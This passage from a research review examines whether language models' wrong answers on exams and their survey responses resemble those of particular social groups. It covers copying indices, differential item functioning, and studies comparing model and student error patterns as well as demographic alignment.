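The denominator is the standard deviation that chance would produce. If a student's ability predicts 70 matches with a standard deviation of 6, and the student has 76, omega is (76 − 70) / 6 = 1, which is ordinary.

For groups, the average of $O-E$ is more useful than omega. Suppose rich students average 70.8 matches with the model when their abilities predict 70.5, and poor students average 52.0 when their abilities predict 52.1. The gap between the groups is 18.8 matches, and ability explains 18.4 of them, leaving 0.4 unexplained.

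Romero and colleagues tested how well this works on twelve Colombian school exams from 2009. They drew 100,000 pairs of students who had sat in different rooms and so couldn't have copied from each other. At a threshold meant to flag one innocent pair in a thousand, the version of omega that has a fixed source and uses the formula above flagged between 0.5 and 1.1 per thousand, depending on the exam. The nominal response model thus predicted chance agreement well across students as a whole, although it could still be slightly wrong for particular groups.

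If the language model's probabilities are available, there is no need to reduce them to a single answer. The same logic gives an excess overlap for each student $h$:

$$X_h=\frac{1}{N}\sum_q\left[P_m(A_{q,h}|q)-\sum_a P_m(a|q)\,\pi_{qa}(\theta_h)\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is the probability the model gave to the student's answer, and the second is the average probability it would give to the answers of students of the same ability. No one seems to use this version in copying cases, where both parties are people, but it follows directly from omega.

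Counting right and wrong matches separately also helps. *Computation of the Response Similarity Index M4 in R* (Zopluoglu, 2019) describes an index that does this. In one example, two strong test-takers gave matching correct answers to 40 of 56 questions and were both wrong on three others. Given their abilities, the chance of at least that much similarity was about 56%, so their close resemblance was not unusual.

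#### Errors in estimating ability

Omega depends on an accurate estimate of each student's ability, but an exam measures ability imperfectly. If a student has a 40% chance of being right on each of 180 questions, luck alone gives the score a standard deviation of nearly four percentage points. Brazilian students' scores have a standard deviation of about 12 points, so roughly a tenth of the variance in scores is due to luck.

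Statistical software often corrects for luck by moving each student's estimated ability towards the average of all students. This is sensible for individuals but distorts comparisons between groups, because it makes rich students look less able than they are and poor students more able. Moving each estimate a tenth of the way to the average would shrink the expected gap in overlap with GPT-3.5 between the two ends of the socioeconomic scale from 0.19 to about 0.17. The missing 0.02, about five times the gap that remained in Locatelli and colleagues' regression, would then look like a special resemblance to rich students. Letting the software estimate a separate average ability for each group solves this, because it then moves each student's estimate towards the average of their own group.

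### Differential item functioning

A researcher needs a language model's answers to calculate omega, but not to look for DIF. Test designers look for DIF by comparing students only with each other, so a researcher can do this before choosing a model. The results then set an upper limit on how much more any model could resemble one group of students than another group of equal ability.

The Mantel-Haenszel method sorts students by score and compares the two groups within each score level. For one question, let $A_k$ and $B_k$ be the numbers of richer students with score $k$ who answered correctly and incorrectly, $C_k$ and $D_k$ the same for poorer students, and $N_k$ the total. The combined odds ratio is

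$$\alpha_{MH}=\frac{\sum_k A_kD_k/N_k}{\sum_k B_kC_k/N_k}$$

A ratio of 1 means no DIF, and a higher ratio means that the question favours the richer group. If 60 of 100 richer students and 50 of 100 poorer students with the same score answer correctly, the ratio at that score is (60 × 50)/(40 × 50), or 1.5. Test designers commonly treat ratios up to about 1.53 as negligible, so they would usually accept a single question with a difference this large.

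Testing each question in a 180-question exam at the 5% level would flag about nine by chance. *Checking Equity* recommends the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of flagged questions that are false positives. With hundreds of thousands of students, though, almost any difference will be statistically significant, so the size of the difference matters more.

Logistic regression does the same job with a formula for the probability $p$ of a correct answer:

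$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1X+\beta_2G+\beta_3XG$$

Here $X$ is the student's score, and $G$ is 1 for the richer group and 0 for the poorer. If $\beta_2$ differs from zero and $\beta_3$ doesn't, one group has an advantage at every score. If $\beta_3$ differs from zero, the advantage changes with the score and may reverse. Mantel-Haenszel can miss a reversal because the advantages at low and high scores partly cancel.

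#### Which score to match on

Both methods usually match students on their total score, which includes the question under study. A lucky guess on that question also raises the total, so the problem of shared luck returns. Researchers can instead match students on their score from the remaining questions. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) notes that students can be matched on criteria other than the total score.

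Matching on the remaining questions can make fair questions look biased when the groups differ in ability. Suppose a rich and a poor student both get 40% of the other 179 questions right. If rich students average 51% and poor ones 20%, the rich student was probably unlucky and the poor one lucky. If luck accounts for a tenth of the variation in scores, the rich student will on average be about three percentage points more likely to answer the next question correctly, so every question would seem to favour the rich slightly even if none did.

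If all the questions separate strong students from weak ones equally well, matching on the total that includes the question avoids this false difference. Real questions vary, so neither this total nor the one that excludes the question is perfect. A careful researcher would report results for both and also run a version that estimates ability separately for each group. For the choice among wrong options, the two totals give the same result, because everyone in that comparison missed the question and including it adds nothing to their totals.

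Questions that show DIF also distort the matching score, so test designers often recompute the score without them and repeat the analysis. This helps only if few questions show DIF.

#### From correct answers to wrong options

Ordinary DIF analysis records only whether an answer is right. An extension takes the students who missed a question, matches them by score, and compares which wrong options they chose. Test designers call a difference in these choices differential distractor functioning. For example, equally able rich and poor students might both have a 50% chance of answering "stateless", so the question shows no DIF. But 30% of the rich students might choose "refugees", compared with 25% of the poor students. When a question has more than two wrong options, multinomial regression, which predicts a choice among several categories, replaces logistic regression.

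These differences, weighted by the model's probabilities, add up to the gap in overlap between equally able students. If $P_R(a|q,\theta)$ and $P_L(a|q,\theta)$ are the shares of richer and poorer students of ability $\theta$ who choose option $a$, the gap is

$$\Delta(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_q\sum_a P_m(a|q)\left[P_R(a|q,\theta)-P_L(a|q,\theta)\right]$$

In the example, a model that gives "stateless" a probability of 0.80 and "refugees" 0.20 would add 0.20 × 0.05, or 0.01, to the sum. A model certain of "refugees" would add 0.05, which is the most any model could add if no option has a larger gap.

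If equally able students from the two groups chose every option at the same rates, no language model could resemble one group more than the other, whatever its training data. If the largest gap between the groups' rates on each question averaged three percentage points, a model's overlap with one group could differ from its overlap with the other by at most 0.03. A researcher could calculate this limit from the student data without running a model. If the limit were tiny, an exam of this kind couldn't reveal a large bias at equal ability, and the researcher would need different questions.

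### An analysis for student-level data

With the option each student chose, the students' backgrounds and a model's probabilities, a researcher could combine these methods as follows.

1. **Choose a model that makes mistakes.** An accuracy of 60% to 80% leaves enough errors to study. Several years of the Brazilian exam would give more questions, and six years would provide about 1,080, above the minimum that Klein and colleagues suggest. Older exams are more likely to be in the training data, however, so the model may have memorised some of the answers.

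2. **Present the options in several orders and average the probabilities.** Some small models favour a position whatever the question. On *ADAGE*, the smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 chose option D 89.6% of the time. Its wrong answers would say nothing about shared misconceptions.

3. **Choose the groups and the main comparison in advance.** Groups with similar average scores, such as two regions, make the cleanest test. Rich and poor students are the more interesting comparison, but it relies more heavily on the correction for ability.

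4. **Estimate how students choose options.** Fit the nominal response model separately for each subject, to allow for differences in subject strengths. Use the same intercepts and slopes for everyone, but let each group have its own average ability.

5. **Calculate the excess overlap.** Find $X_h$ for every student and compare the group averages. Multiplying the difference by 180 turns it into answers per exam, which is easier to judge. A gap of 0.001, for instance, is less than a fifth of an answer.

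6. **Separate right answers from wrong ones.** Do the calculation once for the correct options, to find differences in difficulty alignment, and once for the wrong options on questions that the student missed, to find differences in wrong-answer alignment. The expected values in the second calculation must also be for students who missed the question.

7. **Repeat the analysis on artificial students.** Use the fitted model to generate answers for two groups that differ only in ability. Any gap that appears comes from the method, and the real gap has to be clearly larger.

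8. **Measure the uncertainty across questions as well as students.** Redraw the questions at random, with replacement, and recalculate the gap each time. Redrawing only the students would give a very narrow margin of error that ignored how few questions the model got wrong.

9. **Put real students in the model's place.** Treat several hundred rich and poor students as the source, one at a time, and calculate the same gap for each. Athreya and Malladi used agreement between people as a yardstick for image models in a similar way. If rich students match other rich students by only half an answer more than they match equally able poor ones, a gap of a quarter of an answer for a language model would be fairly large by comparison.

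10. **Look at the questions behind any gap.** If three questions about foreign travel account for most of it, the finding is about foreign travel, and a different exam might not reproduce it.

Software for this mostly exists, but a researcher should check what it counts as a match. The R function *CopyDetect1* accepts only right/wrong scores, so it treats any two wrong answers to a question as identical. Its RDocumentation page also gives omega's formula with expected minus observed matches, the reverse of the usual order. Another R function, *detect_ac*, can calculate omega with a fixed source from the options people chose.

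No published study appears to have done this analysis, or even its central step of comparing a model's wrong answers with those of equally able students from different social groups. The closest is *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026), which looks at students' ability rather than their background. It compares the answers of 168 combinations of model and prompt with students' choices on 502 reading questions. The models and students favoured the same wrong option on 53.9% of the questions, compared with 34.9% for random choice. Some wrong options attract mainly weak students while others also attract strong ones, but the models' answers hardly reflected this difference (a correlation of 0.086). A language model can therefore share students' most common mistakes without making the mistakes of any particular kind of student.

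## Once accuracy is set aside, do models resemble people at all?

With accuracy removed, language models still resemble people a little. They tend to do better on questions that more people get right, and when they make a mistake, they pick the most popular wrong option more often than a random guess would. Both tendencies are weak and vary a lot by subject. The studies that found them pooled all test-takers, so they provide evidence that models resemble students in general, but not that they resemble rich students or any other particular group.

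### Do models fail the questions that people fail?

Researchers can measure difficulty alignment by checking whether a model gives the correct option more probability on questions that more people answer correctly. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) did this in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* with 18 models of different sizes from four families, including Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They used 549 reading, history and economics questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test of American schoolchildren, and 504 reading questions from Cambridge exams for learners of English. They asked each question four times with the options in different orders and averaged the probabilities.

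They then correlated the model's probability for the correct option with the share of test-takers who chose it. Adding the same amount to every probability doesn't change a correlation, so this measure removes the gap in overall accuracy. However, it can't reveal much of a pattern in a model that is right about almost everything.

The correlations were highest for the Cambridge questions at B1, the easiest of the four levels, ranging from 0.32 to 0.56 across models. Even at 0.56, differences in how hard people found the questions account for less than a third of the variation in the model's probabilities. On the American questions, the correlations were weaker, varied by school grade, and were no higher for larger models than for small ones.

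In a second analysis, Säuberli and colleagues compared the models with a pupil of average ability, using NAEP's statistical estimates of how likely such a pupil is to answer each question correctly. Real pupils' results had correlations close to 1 with those estimates, while the models' correlations were low. In fourth-grade history some were negative, meaning those models were more confident on the questions that pupils found harder. A few of these results may be due to chance, because the analysis used many small sets of questions.

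It isn't clear why reading came out best. Models and people may be more alike in how they understand a passage than in how they recall facts. The history and economics questions also had more pictures, which the models received only as written descriptions, so some questions may have been harder for the models than for pupils.

The figures are also a best case. Large models' probabilities were far more concentrated on one answer than the students' answers were, so Säuberli and colleagues adjusted each model's temperature to make its probabilities fit the students' answers as closely as possible, and they used the same questions for the fitting and the test.

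The models' probabilities matched one another much more closely than they matched people's results, especially among models of similar size. If several models all resemble the same social group, those results therefore aren't independent confirmations, because models tend to give the same result when the same questions are hard for them. This may be part of the reason the three models in the Brazilian study had almost identical regression coefficients.

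### Rating a question and answering it

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, found that models agree with each other more than with students, but this finding concerns how hard the models judge a question to be, not which answers they choose. The researchers asked 21 models to rate the difficulty of questions from the US medical licensing exam, Cambridge reading exams and the two parts of the SAT, an American college admissions test. The ratings formed what they call a "machine consensus" that differed from the students' results.

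The models' difficulty ratings barely predicted their own errors. Given one question that a model missed and one that it got right, the model had rated the missed one as harder only about 56% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The machine consensus is therefore a weak predictor of which questions models fail.

Li and colleagues measured that separately. They had the models answer the questions, treated them as a class of 21 students, and estimated each question's difficulty from which models got it wrong. The table gives the rank correlation of both measures with difficulty for people. Its last two columns show how often at least about nine in ten models were right:

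| Test | Average model's ratings | Models' own failures | Questions that 90% of models got right | Same, among the hardest third for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 0.13 | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| Cambridge reading | 0.30 | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.29 | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.41 | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

Li and colleagues write that the models' failures match students' difficulties even less well than the models' ratings do. This is true when the failures are compared with the best raters, which reached 0.36 on the medical exam and 0.56 on SAT mathematics, but the failures match about as well as the average model's ratings.

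On the medical exam, the questions that people find hardest are only slightly harder for the models. Nearly all the models got 70% of the hardest third right, compared with 76% of all questions. A low correlation between difficulty for people and for models is partly unavoidable here, because most models get most questions right, which leaves few failures to rank. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation was still just 0.31 on the Cambridge test, where nearly all the models succeeded on only about a third of the questions.

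Many questions are hard for people and easy for models, but the reverse is rare. Among the third of questions that were easiest for people, at most 1.3% were answered incorrectly by more than half of the models. The models' high accuracy explains some of this imbalance.

Newer models make even fewer mistakes to compare with people's. According to *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 missed only about 30 of 793 Cambridge reading questions.

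### An average score doesn't make a model an average student

A weak model can match a typical student's score without missing the same questions. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) used 489 NAEP questions to place 11 models on the same ability scale as American schoolchildren. When not instructed to act like a child, strong models scored far above the average student. Llama 3.1 70B was above the 95th percentile in mathematics in all three grades. But the older Llama 2 13B was at the 53rd percentile in eighth-grade mathematics, and a Qwen model specialised in mathematics was at the 43rd in twelfth-grade reading.

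Srivatsa and colleagues describe such matches as incidental, and their method of estimating ability supports this. They used the Rasch model, which gives the same estimate to any two test-takers who get the same number of questions right on the same test, regardless of which ones. A model at the 50th percentile could therefore miss a completely different set of questions from the average pupil. The percentile measures how accurate a model is compared with pupils, but not whether the questions pupils find hard are also hard for the model.

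They also told the models to answer like an average pupil in a given grade, which changed the scores unpredictably. In fourth-grade reading, Qwen 2.5 7B fell from the 98th percentile to the 5th, while OpenAI's o3-mini hardly changed. No combination of model and instruction matched the average pupil in every grade and subject. Li and colleagues told models to answer as weak students, which usually changed their accuracy by less than a percentage point.

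Comparing whole subjects is a little more informative, because it shows where test-takers lose marks. Taschetto and Fileto conclude that mathematics is the hardest part of the Brazilian exam for both models and people, and that humanities questions are easier for both. Nine of their ten models did score lowest in mathematics, but people's hardest subject seems to be natural sciences, judging by the share of correct answers. Taschetto and Fileto report that students averaged 34% in mathematics and only 28% in another subject, almost certainly natural sciences. In the published results by socioeconomic level, students at every level also did worse in natural sciences than in mathematics.

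Some newer models resemble students even less. Students do much better in languages than in natural sciences, but o3-mini and o4-mini, two small OpenAI models trained to reason at length, both scored 93% in natural sciences and 87% and 80%, respectively, in languages. GPT-4o, which doesn't have this training, scored 80% in natural sciences and 93% in languages. A model's weakest subjects depend a good deal on how its developer trained it, so a resemblance to people in this respect can disappear with the next model.

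### Similar scores on different questions

A chemistry test shows how little two similar averages can have in common. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, gave the test's 22 questions to six chatbots, an older and a newer one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They ran each chatbot 20 times, which made 120 runs, and compared the answers with those of 931 high school students. The students averaged 71% and the chatbots 76%, but on single questions the gaps were large in both directions:

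| Question | Students right | Chatbots right |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation of matter (17) | 48% | 98% |
| Concentration of a solution after several steps (16) | 43% | 92% |
| Oxidation and reduction (19) | 37% | 80% |
| Diagrams of particles in a solution (6) | 92% | 48% |
| Mass from a volume of gas (14) | 83% | 46% |
| Comparing volumes of gas (15) | 78% | 37% |

Across all 22 questions, the published proportions give a correlation of about −0.07 between the students' results and the chatbots'. How hard a question was for the students therefore essentially doesn't predict how hard it was for the chatbots. The estimate is rough because there are so few questions. The true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.4, a range that includes the weak positive correlations in the larger studies.

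Zeinfeld and colleagues then looked for differential item functioning, treating students and chatbots as the two groups. Logistic regression flagged ten of the 22 chemistry questions. They also compared chatbots with more than 4,800 people on 40 questions from the quantitative part of a university entrance exam, and logistic regression flagged ten of those. The Mantel-Haenszel method flagged many more, but its results table seems to swap which group each question favours. It lists question 6 as favouring the chatbots, although the students did better on it by 44 percentage points.

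To find out how often the methods raise false alarms, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random samples of students and repeated the analysis 50 times. Logistic regression flagged no questions in the entrance exam. In the chemistry test, the three questions it flagged most often barely separated strong students from weak ones, and one of the three was among the original ten.

Even with this check, the 120 chatbot runs are closer to six test-takers than to 120, because twenty runs of one chatbot will repeat many of the same mistakes. A random sample of students doesn't have this repetition. The older and newer chatbots also had very different scores, and pooling them makes it harder to find students of matching ability.

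Two chemistry experts studied the flagged questions and concluded that the chatbots were good at applying fixed rules but weaker at reading diagrams, interpreting subtle wording and carrying out long calculations. These explanations are plausible, but they are tentative because the experts knew which side had done better before they looked for a reason, and they didn't examine any unflagged questions for comparison. If the experts are right, many of the chatbots' failures come from how a question presents information and would have little to do with what any group of students has learned.

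### Do models choose the same wrong options?

There is somewhat better evidence that models resemble people in their wrong answers. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* covers 3,202 four-option questions in subjects from mathematics to humanities, on which students averaged 60.5%. It leaves out the correct option and compares how a model and the students divided their answers among the other three. The correlations were between 0.28 and 0.37 for the five models in the main comparison.

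Each of the ten models chose the students' most common wrong option in 49% to 59% of its errors, compared with the third that random guessing would give. The smallest Qwen model made 1,781 errors and chose this option in 52% of them, while the largest made 435 and chose it in 59%. Larger models made far fewer errors, but their errors were at least as typical of students.

A third is a low baseline, however, because students who miss a question choose its most common wrong option more than a third of the time by definition. In an example from the paper, 30%, 20% and 15% of students choose the three wrong options, so 46% of those who miss the question (30 out of 65) pick the most common one. On questions like this, a model at 49% to 59% would choose the most common wrong option slightly more often than students do.

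The paper also scores each error by dividing the popularity of the option the model chose by the popularity of the most common wrong option. The models averaged between 0.73 and 0.80 when they chose among letters. In the example above, a random guess among the wrong options would score 0.72 on average, almost as high as the 0.78 for a student who answered wrongly. The percentages are better evidence, because their chance level is known.

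The result also depends on how the researchers tested the models. The figures above come from showing the model every option and reading its probabilities for the letters. When the researchers instead scored the wording of each option separately, the correlations fell to between 0.13 and 0.18, and the most common wrong option made up only 39% to 44% of errors. The researchers suggest that using the letters gives a closer match because students also compare the options side by side. But the paper doesn't describe changing the order of the options, so their positions may have contributed to the match. If test writers tend to put tempting options in certain positions and a model tends to choose those positions, it will seem more similar to students than it is.

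Zeinfeld and colleagues' results are compatible with this paper's, although they thought the two disagreed. The chatbots in their study often avoided wrong options that the test designers had written to catch common misconceptions, such as the belief that table salt consists of atoms rather than ions. A chatbot that gets the salt question right 87% of the time avoids that misconception more often than the students, who got it right 56% of the time. It could still choose the same misconception as the students in most of the 13% of cases where it is wrong.

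### Why a simple baseline beats most models

Säuberli and colleagues report the result that is harder to reconcile. They compared each model's whole answer distribution with the students', and used a baseline that gives the correct option the same probability on every question and divides the rest equally among the wrong options. This baseline contains no information about which questions are hard or which wrong options are tempting. Only a few very large models matched the students significantly better than the baseline did, and only on the B1 questions.

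The two studies measure different things. To compare the distributions, Säuberli and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In one common form, for a single question, it is

$$D=\sum_a P_H(a)\ln\frac{P_H(a)}{P_m(a)}$$

where $P_H$ is the students' distribution and $P_m$ the model's. It is zero when the two are identical, and it grows quickly when a model gives very little probability to an option that many students chose. A model can put the wrong options in the right order and still do badly, as in this invented question:

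| | Correct | Wrong option 1 | Wrong option 2 | Wrong option 3 | Divergence from students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 | – |
| Baseline | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Model | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The model ranks the three wrong options in the same order as the students, with a correlation of 0.96 across them. Its divergence is still about five times the baseline's, because it puts too much probability on the first wrong option and too little on the other two. Adjusting the temperature doesn't fully solve this, since the same setting applies to a whole set of questions and may be too high for some and too low for others.

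The divergence also includes the correct option, which usually has the largest share. A model can do worse than the baseline because it overestimates or underestimates how many students will answer correctly, even if it predicts well how the rest divide among the wrong options. The comparison with the baseline therefore can't separate errors about the correct option from errors about which wrong options attract people, although Säuberli and colleagues took the result as evidence that models are bad at predicting the latter.

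The results also depend on which questions each measure includes. The 49% to 59% figures cover only the questions that the model missed, where it gave the highest probability to a wrong option. The divergence covers every question, including the many on which a model gives nearly all its probability to the correct answer. How it divides the rest among the wrong options may be close to arbitrary.

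Models probably have some information about which wrong options are tempting, but not enough to reproduce how people answer. A correlation of 0.3 would be enough to beat random guessing over thousands of questions, but it would leave about 90% of the variation unexplained, making it far too weak to predict the results of a single question.

### Asking models to predict mistakes

Models do no better when researchers ask them directly which wrong answers students choose. In *Foundational ASSIST*, Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026) released 1.7 million answers by 5,000 American students to school mathematics problems. They showed four models 236 multiple-choice problems with the correct answers marked, and asked which wrong option students chose most often. The models were right 35.5% to 47.9% of the time, compared with 35.8% for random choice.

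With 236 problems, chance alone would move a score by about three percentage points, so the two best models (43.6% and 47.9%) could probably predict students' mistakes to some extent. The weakest showed no sign of this ability. The task may understate all the models' ability, because a problem needed only ten responses and one wrong answer to qualify. If only two or three students got a problem wrong, their most common mistake depends partly on luck.

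The models were even worse at finding the least popular wrong option. Three of the four did worse than random choice, and one scored only 20.5%. That model, a version of Qwen that writes out its reasoning before answering, was also worse than the ordinary version at finding the most popular wrong option (40.2% against 47.9%). Worden and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning hurts on a task where a quick association with familiar mistakes works better.

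They also tested whether the models could predict a particular student's answers after seeing at least 50 of that student's earlier ones. Across all problem types, the models predicted the exact answer 36% to 44% of the time. But in most of these cases the student had answered correctly, so a model could match the answer just by solving the problem. When the student's answer was wrong, the models predicted it only 4% to 14% of the time. A low figure is to be expected, because most of the problems had no options to choose from. Seeing more of the student's earlier answers didn't consistently improve the predictions, which suggests that the models weren't learning how that student tended to go wrong.

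These models mostly don't predict students' mistakes well, so they probably haven't learned the typical mistakes of a particular group either, such as students from poor families. As with ratings of difficulty, though, a model could be bad at describing students' mistakes and still make the same ones.

### From students in general to particular groups

None of these studies divides its test-takers by income, race, gender or country, so the likeness they found is only to the average student.

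A model's resemblance to different groups can be compared only if the groups answered the same questions. Säuberli and colleagues found that models resembled intermediate learners of English more closely than they resembled American fourth-graders, but the two groups answered different questions on different subjects, so the gap may come entirely from the tests.

The average student's mistakes also reflect lower-scoring groups more than higher-scoring ones, because people who score lower make more mistakes and so have more influence on which wrong option is most common. Suppose equal numbers of students come from two groups, one right 20% of the time and the other 51%, roughly the rates that the Brazilian regressions imply for the poorest and richest. The lower-scoring group then gives 80 of every 129 wrong answers, or 62%. In Brazil its influence would be larger if more candidates came from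 poor families than from rich ones. A model that matches only the most common mistakes could then seem closer to poorer students, which is the same problem that affects CAPA.

*LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* comes closest to a group breakdown, because it splits students by ability. Wrong options popular with the models were also fairly popular with the students (a correlation of 0.315), but the models' answers did little to predict which ones mainly attract weaker students. If models don't reproduce the difference between weak and strong students, which is large and affects every question, they seem less likely to reproduce subtler differences between equally able students from different backgrounds.

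The same study found one weak similarity related to ability. Questions that separated strong students from weak ones also tended to separate strong models from weak ones, with a rank correlation of 0.23 among questions of the same level. This pattern appeared across different models, but not when a single model was told to answer as a weak, average or strong learner. The model was only about half a percentage point more accurate when answering as a strong learner than as a weak one. A small model may therefore resemble weak students slightly more than a large model does, and not only because its score is closer to theirs.

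A model that only weakly resembles students in general could still resemble one group more strongly. Suppose two equally large groups have results on the same questions that vary by the same amount and have a correlation of 0.95 with each other. If a model's results have a correlation of 0.40 with the average of the two groups, they could have a correlation of 0.39 with each group, or 0.54 with one and 0.25 with the other. The uneven split seems unlikely because the model's failures would have to follow the few differences between the groups almost exactly, but only separate results for each group could rule it out.

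## Does the same problem arise where no answer is correct?

A similar problem arises in opinion polls. They have no correct answers, so a model can't resemble a group by being right, but a model that spreads its answers evenly over the options looks closest to the most divided groups, whatever those groups think. In rating tasks, such as judging whether a comment is offensive, how much people disagree about a comment predicts a model's agreement with them better than their race or gender does. Some differences between groups remain in both kinds of study, though, and may reflect real differences of opinion.

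### Census questions for language models

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. The questions ask for facts about a person, such as their sex, their income and whether they have health insurance. A language model has no sex or income, so none of its answers can be correct. The researchers read each model's probabilities for the option letters, as Santurkar and colleagues had done with opinion polls, and compared them with the 2019 answers of about 3.2 million people.

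They measured how varied a set of answers is by its normalised entropy. If a share $p_a$ of the answers falls on option $a$, and there are $k$ options, this is

$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln k}\sum_a p_a\ln p_a$$

Entropy is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the answers spread evenly over the options. In the census data, it varies a lot between questions: it is close to 1 for sex and much lower for whether the person gave birth in the past year, since most people answer no. For any one model, entropy varied much less between questions. Among base models, which haven't had further training to follow instructions, entropy depended mainly on the model's size.

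Much of the difference between models came from the option letters. All the models tended to favour "A", especially those with no more than a few billion parameters. To remove this effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked each question with the options in many different orders and averaged the results. For example, if a model always gives "A" a probability of 0.80 on a yes-or-no question, "yes" gets 0.80 when it comes first and 0.20 when second, which averages 0.50. Without this adjustment, reversing the options on the question about sex could make GPT-2 seem to represent a mostly female population instead of a mostly male one.

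After the adjustment, the base models' answers were almost perfectly even on every question. As in the example, a model that ignores what the options mean will end up at 0.50, so this result doesn't mean that the models contained an estimate that half of Americans had recently given birth. Models trained to follow instructions gave less even answers, but these generally still varied more than people's did. GPT-4's answers were the closest to the census, but they were closer to it than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

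Later models are also sensitive to how a question is laid out. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave 180 opinion questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its wording. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in people's answers (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

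### Why divided groups look closer

Like Säuberli and colleagues, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to compare models with people, but they put the model's distribution first, which swaps $P_m$ and $P_H$ in the formula. The divergence is then large when a model gives a high probability to an option that few people in the group choose.

Suppose a poll asks whether people agree with a new law. In one group 90% agree, and in another 40% do. The normalised entropy of their answers is 0.47 and 0.97. The table gives the divergence of three invented models from each group:

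| Model's probability for "agree" | Group where 90% agree | Group where 40% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.70 |

The model at 0.50 favours neither side, yet it looks far closer to the divided group. It would also be 0.51 away from a group in which only 10% agree, so two groups with opposite views can be equally far from it. The model at 0.55 leans towards the law, but its divergence is still about nine times smaller for the group that mostly opposes the law than for the group that mostly supports it.

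The reverse happens on an exam, where a confident, accurate model looks closer to the group whose answers concentrate on the correct option. The result here also depends on the measure. The model at 0.50 has an overlap of 0.50 with both groups, while the model at 0.55 has an overlap of 0.54 with the group that supports the law and 0.49 with the other. Researchers would therefore see the effect of variety in this example if they compared whole distributions, but not if they used overlap.

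Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treated the 50 US states as groups and found, as expected, that the more varied a state's answers were, the closer every model was to that state, whether or not they adjusted for option order. States are a fairly easy case, because their census answers differ little and hardly reflect opinions. They therefore repeated the analysis on the polls that Santurkar and colleagues had used, and on international surveys covering about 2,300 questions and 60 national populations. Again, models were closer to groups whose answers were more varied.

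This offers another explanation for some of the 2023 findings. Santurkar and colleagues reported that base models were closest to people who had lower incomes, were politically moderate, or were Protestant or Catholic. In those polls, these groups had the most evenly spread answers in their categories of income, politics and religion. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models matched poorly, had the least evenly spread answers in the categories of age and marital status.

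Before the adjustment for option order, Llama 2 70B Chat and the two Llama 3 Instruct models didn't fit the pattern on the American polls. These models had used the most computing power in training, so they may be the best guide to later models. After the adjustment, they followed the same trend as the rest. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that option order could also explain the shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people that Santurkar and colleagues saw in models trained on human feedback. This is possible, but showing that order can produce such a shift doesn't establish that it caused this one.

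### When models answer too much alike

The probabilities a model gives to option letters may also be a poor guide to what it has learned about people. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) found that these probabilities were badly calibrated and that models did much better when they wrote out the whole distribution as text. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as stand-ins for survey respondents, reports that the option an instruction-tuned model chooses in a written answer often isn't the one it gives the highest probability.

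Models can also have the opposite fault, giving answers that vary too little. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) compared real Americans' views on abortion and immigration with answers that GPT-4 and Llama 405B gave in the role of various subgroups. On abortion, more than 95% of members gave the same answer in 40% of the real subgroups and 80% of the simulated ones. Such a model resembles the one at 0.95 in the table, so it will match united groups better than divided ones if it picks their answer. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) found this pattern in GPT-3.5-Turbo, which failed to match a larger number of subgroups on questions where people's answers varied more.

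The variety of a group's answers can therefore raise or lower its similarity to a model, depending on how concentrated the model's answers are. A researcher has to check that concentration for each model and each way of asking the questions before drawing conclusions from a ranking of groups.

### Rating offensive comments

Companies and researchers increasingly use language models to label text, for example to find abusive comments. People disagree about what is offensive, so a model's labels may match some groups' judgments better than others'. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2025) describes early studies with conflicting results. Sun and colleagues found that models agreed most with White people and women, but Schäfer and colleagues used the same data and found no such result for women. Santy and colleagues used different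 data and found the closest match with Asian Americans. The 2024 preprint by Alipour and colleagues also cites a study by Movva and colleagues, who found no clear pattern.

Alipour and colleagues tested three models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Solar 10.7B, on five datasets with about 220,000 labels. They told the models nothing about the annotators, the people who had labelled the comments. The models matched White annotators more closely than Black annotators in all five datasets, and no other difference between groups was that consistent. In one dataset, GPT-4o mini's ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with White annotators' average ratings and 0.42 with Black annotators'. In another, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.42. The models matched women better than men in four datasets, but men better in the fifth.

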